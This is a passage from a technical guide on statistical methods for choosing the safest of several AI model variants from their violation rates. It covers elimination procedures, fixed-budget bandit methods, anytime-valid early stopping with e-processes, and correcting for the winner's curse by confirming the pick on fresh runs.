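Each pair now has its own triangle, which is larger for noisier pairs. With 400 initial runs of each variant, h² is about 7.4. The limit for B and C starts at 18 violations and falls to zero after about 3,600 runs of each variant.

This procedure gains from running all variants on the same prompts because it uses $S^2$, the variance of the differences, which falls when two variants fail on the same prompts. Rinott's procedure uses each variant's own variance, which stays the same whether or not the variants share prompts. In the earlier example, where A and B misbehave only on the same difficult tenth of the prompts, the variance of the differences falls from 0.058 to 0.0436. This makes their triangle a quarter shorter and a quarter lower, and the tester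 doesn't have to specify the pairing. If all five variants misbehave only on those prompts, sharing them cuts the expected total from about 4,800 runs to 3,600.

The first batch must be large enough to contain violations. With 20 runs of each variant, there is a 36% chance that neither B nor C shows any. $S^2$ for that pair and the limit are then both zero, so whichever of the two commits a violation first is dropped. In about 40% of such cases, that would be B. The guarantee assumes measurements that follow a bell curve, which single yes-or-no scores do not, and it covers only cases where the best variant leads by at least δ.

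### Eliminating without δ

Fan, Hong and Nelson's procedure, which needs no δ, replaces the closing triangle with a region that keeps widening. Let t be n divided by the current estimate of $S^2$. The tester drops a variant when its score is worse than a survivor's by at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\left(c + \ln(t+1)\right)(t+1)}}{t}, \qquad c = -2\ln\left(\frac{2\alpha}{K-1}\right)$$

When two variants are equally safe, chance alone produces a difference in their violation counts that grows roughly with the square root of n. When one is safer, the difference grows in proportion to n. The test's limit on the difference grows at a rate between these two, so any real gap, however small, will eventually cross it, while chance alone seldom will. If two variants tie for best, the test may never end. Fan and colleagues also offer a version that stops early when the tester supplies a δ, and it guarantees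 good selection as well as correct selection.

Bandit researchers developed a similar method, *successive elimination*, in 2002. The tester puts an interval around each variant's score and drops a variant once its interval lies entirely above the leader's. The intervals must all be correct at every stage at once, since the tester checks them repeatedly. In the version that Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, include in their comparison, each interval extends this far either side of the score:

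$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(\pi^2 K n^2 / 3\alpha\right)}{n}}$$

The table shows how many runs each variant would get if violations arrived at exactly the true rates. The error level is 5%, and δ is one point for the procedures that use it.

| Procedure | E | A and D, each | B and C, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulson | 750 | 1,350 | 2,240 | 7,900 |
| Kim–Nelson, separate prompts | 630 | 860 | 1,210 | 4,800 |
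| Kim–Nelson, same prompts | 450 | 650 | 940 | 3,600 |
| Fan–Hong–Nelson, separate prompts | 790 | 2,620 | 9,530 | 25,100 |
| Successive elimination | 70,000 | 311,000 | 1,360,000 | 3.4 million |

Kim–Nelson does better than Paulson here mainly because it uses the actual noise of B and C, which is lower than the noise Paulson assumes, that of a 4% rate. Testing without a δ takes about five times as many runs, and about three quarters of those runs go to B and C. A developer who would accept C should therefore state a δ.

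Successive elimination with these intervals is impractical at these rates, partly because the intervals allow for far more noise than rare violations produce. Their constants are also loose, and a better theoretical growth rate doesn't always make up for that. In Jamieson and Nowak's simulations, an elimination algorithm with the best known theoretical growth rate barely beat uniform sampling under the same stopping rule.

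### Spending exactly 10,000 runs

A developer with a fixed budget can set the elimination dates in advance. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed *successive rejects*, which drops one variant at a time. With T runs and K variants there are K − 1 phases. In phase k, the tester runs the survivors equally until each has had

$$n_k = \frac{T-K}{\overline{\log}(K)\,(K+1-k)}, \qquad \overline{\log}(K) = \frac{1}{2} + \sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac{1}{i}$$

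runs in total, rounded up, and then drops the one with the worst score. For five variants and 10,000 runs, the first to go has had 1,121 runs, the next 1,402, the third 1,869, and the two finalists 2,803 each. The chance of a wrong pick is about 0.8%, against 2.1% with equal shares.

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduces *sequential halving*, which drops about half the remaining variants after each round. For K variants, it divides the budget equally among log₂ K rounds, rounded up. With five variants and a budget of about 10,000 runs, each of the three rounds has about 3,333 runs.

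| Round | Variants in the test | New runs of each | Total for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 666 | 666 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,111 | 1,777 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,666 | 3,443 |

In the first round, the developer should expect about 13 violations from B, 20 from C, 27 each from A and D, and 40 from E. The developer will most likely drop E and either A or D. There is only about a 0.1% chance of dropping B, because at least three other variants would have to do better. The developer drops one more variant after the second round, and the last round usually compares B with C.

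The total chance of a wrong pick is about 0.5%, the same as for the OCBA split made with full knowledge of the rates. This assumes the developer compares the surviving variants on all their runs so far. If each round counted only its own runs, the final round would use 1,666 runs per variant, and the chance of a wrong pick would rise to about 3%, higher than with equal shares.

Sequential halving also suits the way developers usually run evaluations. It needs only three batches, so thousands of runs can go in parallel. Paulson's and Kim–Nelson's procedures, in their basic form, run each remaining variant once, then check which variants to drop before running any again.

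### The sum of inverse squared gaps

Distinguishing a variant from the best takes a number of runs roughly proportional to 1/gap². Adding this up over the weaker variants gives a measure of how difficult the whole problem is:

$$H = \sum_{i \ne b}\frac{1}{\text{gap}_i^2}$$

In the running case, C contributes 10,000, A and D 2,500 each, and E 625, for a total difficulty of 15,625, almost two thirds of it from C. Audibert and colleagues also add a term for the best variant, based on its lead over the runner-up, which brings the sum to 25,625. Giving every variant an equal share of the runs corresponds to a sum of 5 × 10,000 = 50,000, as if each were as difficult to separate from B as C is.

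Their error bound uses a close relative, $H_2$. To calculate it, rank the variants from best to worst, multiply each one's rank by its 1/gap², and take the largest result. (The best variant again uses the runner-up's gap.) In the running case this comes from C, in second place, so $H_2$ is 20,000. Audibert and colleagues proved that for successive rejects

$$P(\text{wrong pick}) \le \frac{K(K-1)}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{T-K}{\overline{\log}(K)\,H_2}\right)$$

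The bound for sequential halving is

$$P(\text{wrong pick}) \le 3\log_2 K\,\exp\left(-\frac{T}{8\,H_2\log_2 K}\right)$$

Its advantage is that the factor in front grows with the logarithm of K, while the other's grows with K squared. With a thousand variants, that factor is about 30 instead of 500,000.

Both exponents contain a logarithm of K, and Carpentier and Locatelli proved in 2016 that no algorithm can remove it on every problem. Audibert and colleagues have an algorithm whose bound lacks the logarithm in the exponent, but tuning it requires the sum of inverse squared gaps, which nobody knows before the test.

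### Bounds that assume far too much noise

For the running case with 10,000 runs, these two bounds come to 7.6 and 6.8. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bounds give no guarantee, although the actual error probabilities are 0.8% and 0.5%. To bring the bound down to 5%, the developer would need about 189,000 runs with successive rejects and 1.8 million with sequential halving.

Much of the excess arises because the bounds have to hold for any score between 0 and 1. Such a score can have a variance as high as 0.25, which a yes-or-no score reaches at a rate of 50%. At a 3% violation rate, the variance is only 0.029. The number of runs needed is proportional to the variance, so these bounds require roughly eight times as many runs as necessary. For B and C together, the factor is about ten.

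Audibert and colleagues use *Hoeffding's inequality*, by which the chance that B looks no better than C after n runs of each is at most $e^{-n\,\text{gap}^2}$. With 2,803 runs of each, that is 76%. The *Chernoff bound* for yes-or-no scores uses the rates themselves:

$$\left(\sqrt{p_1p_2} + \sqrt{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}\right)^{2n}$$

This gives 5.5%, which is still cautious because the true figure is 0.8%, but a developer could plan with it. Audibert and colleagues' proof bounds the error by a sum of such pairwise chances over all the phases. At the true rates, that sum falls to 5% at about 109,000 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and at about 10,800 with the Chernoff bound.

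*Bernstein's inequality* helps when the tester needs an interval around a score. With probability at least 1 − α, the score is too low by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{3n}$$

For C with 2,000 runs and α at 5%, this is 1.0 point, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.7. If the tester estimates σ² from the same runs, an *empirical* Bernstein bound adds a larger second term to cover the error in that estimate. Intervals based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how easily a tester can distinguish two violation rates from data, also become narrower at low rates. Many software packages for best-arm identification default to Hoeffding's intervals, so a developer using one should check which kind it uses.

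### When equal shares win

The loose bounds don't show whether elimination beats equal sampling, because an algorithm may do much better than its bound. Wang and colleagues therefore worked out exactly how fast the error of successive rejects shrinks for yes-or-no scores as the budget grows. They found that equal sampling does better on some problems. With success rates of 50%, 30% and 30%, for example, successive rejects needs about 1% more runs than equal sampling to reach the same error when the budget is large.

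If all four rivals in the running case had a rate of 4%, the disadvantage would be about 4% by their formula. When the weaker variants are all alike, dropping one early saves little, and the procedure may drop the best one on the basis of a small sample. But this result applies to extremely small error probabilities, and at 10,000 runs successive rejects would still make fewer mistakes than equal shares in this case.

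A more cautious kind of elimination avoids the problem. Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025), in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, proved that with three or more options, some simple designs beat equal shares in every case. In one of them, the developer spends a little over half the budget testing all the options equally, drops the worst, and divides the rest equally among those left. With five variants, the first batch takes five eighths of the budget, or 1,250 runs per variant. The four remaining variants end up with about 2,190 runs each, and the chance of a wrong pick falls from 2.1% to 1.7%.

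That gain is small compared with sequential halving's, but Imbens and colleagues' guarantee covers every set of averages with a single best option. The proof assumes bell-curve measurements with equal variances and a large budget. They also simulated a charity experiment with four options in which only about 2% of people gave anything, so the data, like safety scores, were mostly zeros. The two designs did about equally well with small samples, and elimination did better as the samples grew.

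Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, had asked whether any method could beat equal shares in this way, and also whether one method could be the best on every problem. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved that with three or more options, none can. The comparison is with a tester who knows the true rates and chooses the best fixed split. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which it needs at least

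$$1 + \sum_{j=3}^{K}\frac{1}{\left(1+\sqrt{j-1}\right)^2}$$

times as many runs as that tester for the same very small error. For five variants this is 1.42, or 42% more runs.

The proof uses a set of problems that can all produce the same misleading data. In one problem, the tester can avoid being misled only by running the first two options many times, and in the others, only by running a third option, or a fourth, many times. While the data look the same, the tester can't tell which problem is the real one, and any way of dividing the runs gives too few to the options that matter in at least one problem. The theorem covers yes-or-no scores, but like Wang and colleagues' result, it describes what happens as the budget becomes very large. A developer with 10,000 runs shouldn't expect to find a method that is best for every set of rates, and can reasonably choose one that works well for the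 rates they think plausible.

*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for converting any algorithm with a guaranteed error level into one for a fixed budget. The converted algorithm needs about the same number of runs up to logarithmic factors, but those factors can still multiply the number of runs substantially in a test the size of a safety evaluation.

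### Many variants and wide gaps

Elimination saves the most when there are many clearly bad variants. Suppose the developer adds 27 variants to the running case, each with a violation rate of 10%, and still has 10,000 runs. If the runs are split equally, each of the 32 variants gets about 312, and the developer has about a 29% chance of not picking B. Sequential halving cuts that chance to about 3%. It takes five rounds, starting with 62 runs of each variant, and the two finalists get about 1,940 runs each in total. Together, the 27 extra variants add only 4,219 to the sum of inverse squared gaps, less than half of what C adds alone.

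With only two variants, the tester can't drop either one before the end, so both fixed-budget methods split the runs equally. Dropping variants early also helps little if all the rivals are about equally close to the best one. If the first round is so short that most variants show no violations, the tester drops variants almost at random.

Sequential halving is also a poor design for comparing every candidate with A. It will usually drop A after 666 or 1,777 runs, because A isn't the safest, and that is too few for a reliable comparison. A developer who wants to certify the winner as safer than A should keep A in the test until the end or plan fresh runs of both.

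Elimination often suits choosing a prompt for a language model, since a developer can generate dozens of candidates in minutes and many will be poor. In *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) treated each prompt as an arm and applied sequential halving and *continuous rejects*, a version of successive rejects that may drop a prompt after any run. They tested 30 candidate prompts with 150 runs in total on 12 tasks. With GPT-3.5, the prompts chosen by sequential halving scored 15% higher on average than those chosen by giving each prompt an equal share of the runs, and those chosen by continuous rejects scored 12% higher.

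The advantage shrank as the budget grew. At ten runs per prompt, continuous rejects was still about 10% ahead, but at 30 all the methods did about equally well because they could all find the best prompt. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy, which a tester can learn something about from just five runs. That is far too few to learn much about a violation rate of a few per cent, so a developer choosing system prompts for safety needs a much longer first round.

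## Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Elimination procedures check the results repeatedly, and their limits allow for this. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single check, so if the developer applies one to A and a candidate every few hundred runs and stops at the first significant result, the rate of false claims rises well above the stated error level.

### What repeated looks cost

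Suppose the developer plans 2,000 runs each of A and D, which are equally safe, and applies a two-sided 5% test after every 400 runs of each. Each of the five tests has a 5% chance of showing a false difference. The developer stops at the first significant result and otherwise continues, so the chance of finding a false difference at some point in the evaluation is higher than 5%. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published the classic analysis of this problem in 1969.

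| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Checking the results five times against the one-sided threshold of 1.645 from the opening section, and stopping at the first pass, raises D's chance of a false certificate from 5% to about 13%. Five independent tests would raise it to 23%, but the increase is smaller here because each check includes the data from the earlier ones. With unlimited checks, the chance approaches 100%, because a random difference measured in standard errors eventually passes any fixed threshold. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) counts this kind of stopping as *p-hacking*.

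### Wald's test and planned looks

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s for quality control. It compares two specific hypotheses by keeping a running ratio of how well each predicts the data.

Suppose the developer gives every prompt to both A and B, and their failures are independent. Exactly one of them violates on 5.8% of prompts, and on about 67% of those the violator is A. One hypothesis is that each disagreement is a coin toss, and the other is that A is the violator 67% of the time. Each disagreement against A multiplies the ratio by 0.67/0.5, or 1.34, and each one against B multiplies it by 0.33/0.5, or 0.66. For an error level α and a chance β of missing a real difference, the developer certifies B when the ratio reaches

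$$\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

and gives up when it falls to β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 20%, these limits are 16 and 0.21. The test takes about 570 pairs on average for B and about 310 for D, while a fixed one-sided test takes about 900 in either case. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same two error rates has a smaller average.

The test is optimal only when one of the two hypotheses is true. C lies between them, and the test would certify it only about 30% of the time, about as often as a fixed test with 900 runs would. The test also has no maximum length.

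*Group-sequential designs* keep the guarantee. The tester schedules the looks at the data in advance and raises the threshold to account for them. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces the classical versions to Pocock in 1977 and to O'Brien and Fleming in 1979. For five looks at a two-sided 5% level, Pocock's design requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors at every look instead of 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's requires 4.56 at the first look, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. To keep 80% power for A against B, the maximum number of runs of each variant rises from 1,140 to about 1,400 with Pocock's design, but only to about 1,170 with O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's design makes very early stopping easier. Either works well for a developer who runs evaluations in large batches and can keep to a schedule.

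### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* needs no schedule. It gives an interval after every run, and the chance that any of them ever misses the true rate is at most α. An ordinary 95% interval is correct 95% of the time only if the tester chose the number of runs beforehand. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds the sequence by testing every possible rate after each run and keeping those that the data have not yet ruled out.

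A confidence sequence allows early stopping but is wider than an ordinary interval. If B has 40 violations in 2,000 runs, the ordinary interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.6%, while a confidence sequence designed for yes-or-no scores runs from about 1.0% to 3.4%. If B's violation rate stayed at 2%, the sequence would fall wholly below 3% after about 3,800 runs.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses sequential bounds to sort individual prompts into three groups: those where the model's violation rate is within a set limit, those where it is above the limit, and those still undecided when the runs are used up. A test to certify that a variant is below a limit also needs to allow for an undecided result.

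### Betting against the claim

An *e-process* measures evidence against a hypothesis as the wealth of a gambler who bets against it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

The hypothesis being tested is that B is no safer than A. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each prompt, bets a fraction f of it at even odds that only A will violate. If only A violates, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + f. If only B violates, it is multiplied by 1 − f. If both are safe or both violate, it stays the same. When B is no safer than A, A is the violator in at most half of the prompts where only one model violates, so the average wealth can't rise above 1. Large wealth is therefore evidence that B is safer.

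*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, makes this exact. If the hypothesis is true, then for any c

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

Suppose the tester stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and let q be the chance that this ever happens. The average final wealth is then at least 20q. It can't exceed 1, so q is at most 1/20, or 5%.

Because of the word "ever", the 5% covers the whole history of the wealth, so the tester can check after every prompt, stop for any reason, or add more runs after an inconclusive result. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which applies e-processes to tests of AI models, explicitly allows stopping because the budget has run out.

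### A and B, prompt by prompt

Wealth grows fastest with a stake of 34%, which is twice A's share of the disagreements minus 1. Each disagreement then multiplies the wealth by 1.34 or 0.66, the same factors as in Wald's test. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) states more generally that an e-process built from such ratios is Wald's test without the lower limit.

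The average growth in the logarithm of the wealth per disagreement is

$$0.67\ln(1.34) + 0.33\ln(0.66) \approx 0.06$$

For the wealth to reach 20, its logarithm must grow by ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 50 disagreements. At 5.8 disagreements per 100 prompts, that is about 860 pairs. The last bet usually leaves the wealth somewhat above 20, so the true averages are about 52 disagreements and 900 pairs.

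A fixed one-sided test with 80% power also needs about 900 runs of each variant, but it fails to certify B one time in five. The e-process almost always certifies B if the developer keeps running pairs. Half the time it finishes within about 690 pairs, and one time in five it needs more than about 1,300. With a cap of 1,300 pairs, it therefore has the same 80% power as the fixed test and uses about 750 pairs on average, one sixth fewer. This reduction doesn't apply to D, because a test of two equally safe variants nearly always runs to the cap.

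Being able to stop at any time also means that the test requires stronger evidence. After 50 disagreements, the wealth exceeds 20 if A was the violator in 34 of them, but is only about 13 if A was the violator in 33. A test planned for exactly 50 disagreements would need A to be the violator in only 32.

In the earlier McNemar example, A and B share many failures, and A is the only one to violate in 83% of their disagreements. The e-process then needs only about 13 disagreements, or 450 pairs. For groups of related prompts, such as rewordings, the tester can follow *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* and place one bet on each independent group's average result.

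### The cost of not knowing the best bet

The 34% stake depends on the true rates. With half that stake, the test takes about 1,200 pairs instead of 900. With twice that stake, the wealth shrinks in the long run, and about a quarter of tests never certify B. Betting too little is therefore safer than betting too much. A stake set for B is too large for C, whose best stake is 15%. Even at 15%, certifying C takes about 4,100 pairs.

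A tester can avoid choosing by dividing the initial wealth among all possible stakes and letting each part grow or shrink separately. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, use a mixture of this kind and cite a limit on its cost. After n disagreements, the mixture has at least

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

of the wealth that the best fixed bet would have earned. After 100 disagreements, not knowing the best bet has therefore cost at most a factor of 20. In the running case, the developer would need roughly 85 disagreements, or 1,450 pairs. Leaving out the bets that B is the more frequent violator reduces this to about 1,200 pairs.

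Another solution is to learn the stake from earlier results, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* does. The tester must set each stake before seeing the result it applies to, or the game is no longer fair.

### The fewest runs any method can need

Garivier and Kaufmann also proved a lower limit on the average number of runs. It applies to every method that picks the best variant with an error of at most α, whatever the true rates are, as long as there is a single best variant. Let kl(x, y) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one run gives against rate y when the true rate is x. Then

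$$E[\text{runs}] \ge T^* \times \mathrm{kl}(\alpha, 1-\alpha), \qquad \frac{1}{T^*} = \max_{w}\,\min_{\lambda}\,\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{kl}(p_i, \lambda_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of runs that goes to variant i, and λ is a set of rates under which some other variant would be best. The minimum finds the false set of rates that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum finds the shares that rule it out fastest.

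For A and B alone, the hardest case to exclude is that both rates are about 2.9%. T* is about 570 and the other factor is 2.65 at a 5% error level, so the minimum is about 1,510 runs, or 755 of each variant. The e-process with the best stake, at 900 pairs, comes within 20% of it. (The limit assumes that the variants fail independently, so pairing can beat it when they share failures. Wald's test can also beat it, because that test sometimes gives up.)

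For all five variants, the minimum is about 6,000 runs, with 45% going to B, 40% to C, 7% each to A and D, and 2% to E. The Kim–Nelson procedure takes fewer runs, about 4,800, because its guarantee applies only when the lead is at least δ.

Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, *Track-and-Stop*, approaches this minimum without knowing the rates. After t runs of K variants in total, the tester:

1. calculates the shares that would be best if the current scores were the true rates;
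2. runs the variant furthest below its share, unless some variant has had fewer than about √t runs, in which case that one goes next;
3. compares the leader with each rival, measuring how much better the data fit if the leader is safer than if the rival is at least as safe;
4. stops when the logarithm of the smallest of these ratios exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/α).

The minimum number of runs in step 2 prevents an unlucky start from excluding a variant for good, the same danger that affects OCBA.

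As α approaches zero, the average number of runs approaches the lower limit, but at α = 5% it is still far above it. The threshold in step 4 would be about 15.5, versus 2.65 in the lower limit, and the running case would take about 35,000 runs. Garivier and Kaufmann suggest a smaller threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/α). They could not prove it valid, but in their simulations it was still too cautious. It would bring the total to about 12,000 runs, which is still more than the developer can do.

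In the paper's simulations with a 10% error level, Track-and-Stop needed about 4,050 runs to find the best of four options with success rates of 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%, while an older elimination method needed 9,590. Elimination with the new stopping rule needed 4,516, so most of the improvement came from the stopping rule. Choosing which option to run mattered more with five options at 30%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18%, where Track-and-Stop needed 1,406 runs and elimination with the new stopping rule needed 3,078.

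### Stopping when an estimate is precise

In August 2026, optstop, the UK AI Security Institute tool that Pilditch describes, applied early stopping to a different goal. It stops testing a model on a task when the *credible interval* for the model's score becomes narrower than a chosen width. This interval contains the true score with a stated Bayesian probability, 97% by default. A second rule stops the test if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

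Pilditch validated the tool in nine conditions, combining three kinds of score (yes-or-no, ordered grades and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Each condition used about 200 items with ten answers to each and a width of five points. The tool recorded when it would have stopped, but the full test continued. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The score at the stopping point differed from the full score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

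The condition most like the running case was a mathematics test that GPT-3.5 Turbo passed about 5% of the time. Optstop would have ended it after 318 of 2,000 trials, but precision to within five points is not enough to establish a two-point difference. If the developer stopped A and B after 318 independent runs each, a one-sided 5% test would certify B only about 43% of the time. Pilditch's check of that mathematics test could not rule out that stopping early had shifted the score by more than two points.

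When the estimated rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so that rare events have more time to appear. In a simulation with a success rate of about 0.65%, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without this rule, but stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. None of the nine conditions had a rate low enough to trigger the rule. The rule applies only to low rates, so a developer must code violations as 1 and safe answers as 0. With the opposite coding, a very safe variant would score above 99% and the rule would not apply.

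### Whether Bayesian conclusions depend on the stopping rule

Pilditch justifies optstop partly by the *stopping rule principle*. Under this principle, the reason for stopping a test shouldn't change a Bayesian conclusion, because that conclusion depends only on the data and on the *prior*, the tester's starting assumptions about the rates. If the true rates follow the prior, then among all the tests that end with a 95% probability that the candidate is safer, it is in fact safer in about 95%, however the testers decided to stop.

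The objection is that this describes an average over the prior, while the developer wants protection in the case at hand. With a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the probability that D is safer than A reaches 95% at almost the same point as a one-sided 5% test reaches significance. A developer who checks five times would therefore certify D about 13% of the time even if it were exactly as safe as A. A Bayesian can reply that this prior gives exact ties zero probability, but a candidate that differs from A by one line in its system prompt may well be almost tied with it.

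*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayes factors are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. A Bayes factor is the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data, each averaged over its prior. If one hypothesis is that every disagreement is a coin toss, the Bayes factor against it is an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies. The mixture of bets described earlier is one such Bayes factor. With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 20 also means a probability of about 95% that the variants differ. A Bayesian who starts with those odds can therefore stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20 and keep the false-claim rate to at most 5%. This protection is lost if the prior gives no weight to the variants being equal.

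A developer who publishes a certificate with a stated error level should use a method that keeps that level whatever the true rates are. For internal choices, a Bayesian rule may be good enough if the prior is realistic. The statistical model also matters. In Pilditch's simulations with fixed numbers of trials, intervals meant to contain the true rate with 94% probability did so only about 80% of the time.

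### Sequential methods for language models in 2026

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to rank models by human preference. For each pair of models, the method runs two opposing bets, one on each model, and stops when the wealth from either bet reaches 1/α. The expected number of judgments is roughly ln(1/α) divided by the growth rate of the winning bet. A sorting algorithm decides which pairs to compare, and comparisons that look likely to need many judgments get a larger α within a fixed total.

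On three datasets with 17 to 46 models, their quicksort version used between 7% and 22% of the available judgments. Its rankings agreed with the full preference data almost as well as rankings built from every judgment. On the largest set of models, for example, agreement was 61.0% with quicksort and 62.6% with every judgment.

They also choose prompts that seem likely to separate the two models, and weight the results to keep the test valid. With this method, the comparison ended sooner than with uniform sampling in only 57% to 59% of trials. The gain may be smaller for rare violations. If A and B misbehave only on a difficult tenth of the prompts, as in the earlier example, the formula from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues implies an improvement of about 2%. Hsu and Shekhar, who estimate a single model's score, also found that uniform sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules.

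Hait's method compares two systems using a confidence sequence for their paired difference, and stops when the interval excludes zero. It is designed for prompts that fall into categories, such as kinds of harm, where the mix of categories in the test may differ from the mix in use. If the tester draws prompts in the proportions expected in use, a single sequence covers the overall difference. If the tester oversamples some categories, each result needs a weight to correct for this, and large weights widen the interval.

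Guaranteeing a result for every category takes many more runs. Hait works out a simple case with J equally important and equally noisy categories. If the tester keeps a separate interval for each category and adds them up, the interval for the overall difference is at least √J times as wide, and establishing the same overall gap takes about J times as many runs. With ten kinds of harm, the 900 pairs for A and B would become at least 9,000 pairs, or 18,000 runs. The developer should therefore decide before testing whether the certificate has to cover each kind of harm or only the total.

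## Confirming the chosen variant on fresh runs

The methods for early stopping guard against errors in a comparison that the developer chose beforehand. A developer who picks the best-scoring candidate after seeing all the scores can still wrongly conclude that it is safer than A, because it scored best partly by luck.

### The winner's curse

Suppose all five variants have a true violation rate of 4% and get 2,000 runs each. Each score has a standard error of 0.44 points, and the lowest of five such scores falls 1.16 standard errors below the truth on average. The best-looking variant will therefore show a rate of about 3.5%, even though its true rate is 4%. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, explains that a candidate is most likely to win when its score is unusually good by chance. This biases the winner's score, and an ordinary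 95% interval around it contains the truth less than 95% of the time.

The bias also leads to false certificates. If the four candidates are all exactly as safe as A, and the developer tests the best-scoring one against A on the same runs used to choose it, with a one-sided 5% threshold, that candidate passes about 14% of the time.

The winner's curse is worst when the variants are close together. In the running case, B nearly always wins because it is safer, and the winner's score is too low by less than 0.03 percentage points on average. But in the 2% of tests that C wins, C scores about 2.3% instead of its true 3%. The developer can't tell from the scores whether the safer variant won.

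Trying more variants makes the bias larger. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated variants that all had the same success rate of about 60% and scored each on 500 test items. The best score was too high by 1.5 points with three variants and by 4.0 points with 50. In 94% of comparisons, a team that tried 50 variants appeared to beat a team that tried three, though all the variants were equally good. In a related simulation, ordinary 95% intervals around the winner's score contained the true value 95.7% of the time with one variant but only 49.3% of the time with 50, because the intervals were wide enough but centred on a score that was too high.

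Their remedy is a method called SIREN, which is unrelated to Anthropic's sandbox test. It starts after the search for good prompts has ended, with a fixed shortlist and a new pool of test items. It splits the pool in half ten times, each time using one half to set a weight for every prompt on the shortlist and the other half to measure the weighted average score. SIREN reports the mean of the ten results, with an interval that accounts for random variation in both halves.

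Zhang and colleagues tested this on mathematics and law questions with 11 open-weight models, two methods of searching for prompts and four search budgets, a total of 176 cases. In each case they asked whether the tuned system really beat the default prompt. Using the winner's own score led to the right answer in 109 cases, and using SIREN did in 167.

Most of that difference comes from how the comparison defined the right answer. It used the performance of a mixture of the shortlisted prompts, in which a prompt that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight. That is close to the average of the whole shortlist, while a developer normally deploys one prompt. When the researchers compared each method with its own target, both gave the right answer in 165 cases, and the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high on average. This check treats the recorded scores as the truth,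 so it leaves out any luck already in them. A developer who will release a single variant needs that variant's violation rate, and the simplest way to estimate it is to run the variant again.

### 4,000 runs to choose, 6,000 to confirm

*Fresh runs* are runs made after the choice that played no part in it. Only the chosen variant and A need them.

The developer might use 4,000 runs to choose a candidate, 1,000 for each of the four. A needs none of these runs because it will be in the final comparison anyway. The developer then picks B about 92% of the time and C nearly all the rest. Sequential halving would raise B's chance to about 95%. The developer uses the other 6,000 runs to compare the chosen candidate with A, 3,000 each. An ordinary one-sided 5% test on those runs is valid however the developer made the choice.

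The test confirms the pick 99.8% of the time if it is B, but only 68% of the time if it is C. The table compares this split of the 10,000 runs with two others.

| Runs to choose | Fresh runs of A and of the pick | Chance of picking B | Power if the pick is B | Power if the pick is C | Chance of certifying B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4,000 each | 83% | over 99.9% | 78% | 95% |
| 4,000 | 3,000 each | 92% | 99.8% | 68% | 97% |
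| 6,000 | 2,000 each | 96% | 98% | 53% | 96% |

The exact division matters little here because B is so much safer than A. A developer who expects only a small improvement should save more runs for confirmation.

Pairing helps in this stage too. If A and C misbehave only on the same difficult tenth of the prompts, as in the earlier example, running both on the same 3,000 prompts raises the power for C from 68% to 82%. The developer can also use an e-process for the confirmation, which will usually let them stop testing B well before 3,000 pairs.

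The confirmation should use only the fresh runs, because adding the chosen variant's first 1,000 runs would bring back part of the bias. The prompts should be new as well. The variant may have won because the first set of prompts happened to suit it, and new answers to those prompts would repeat the advantage. A developer with a limited stock of prompts should divide them before testing anything.

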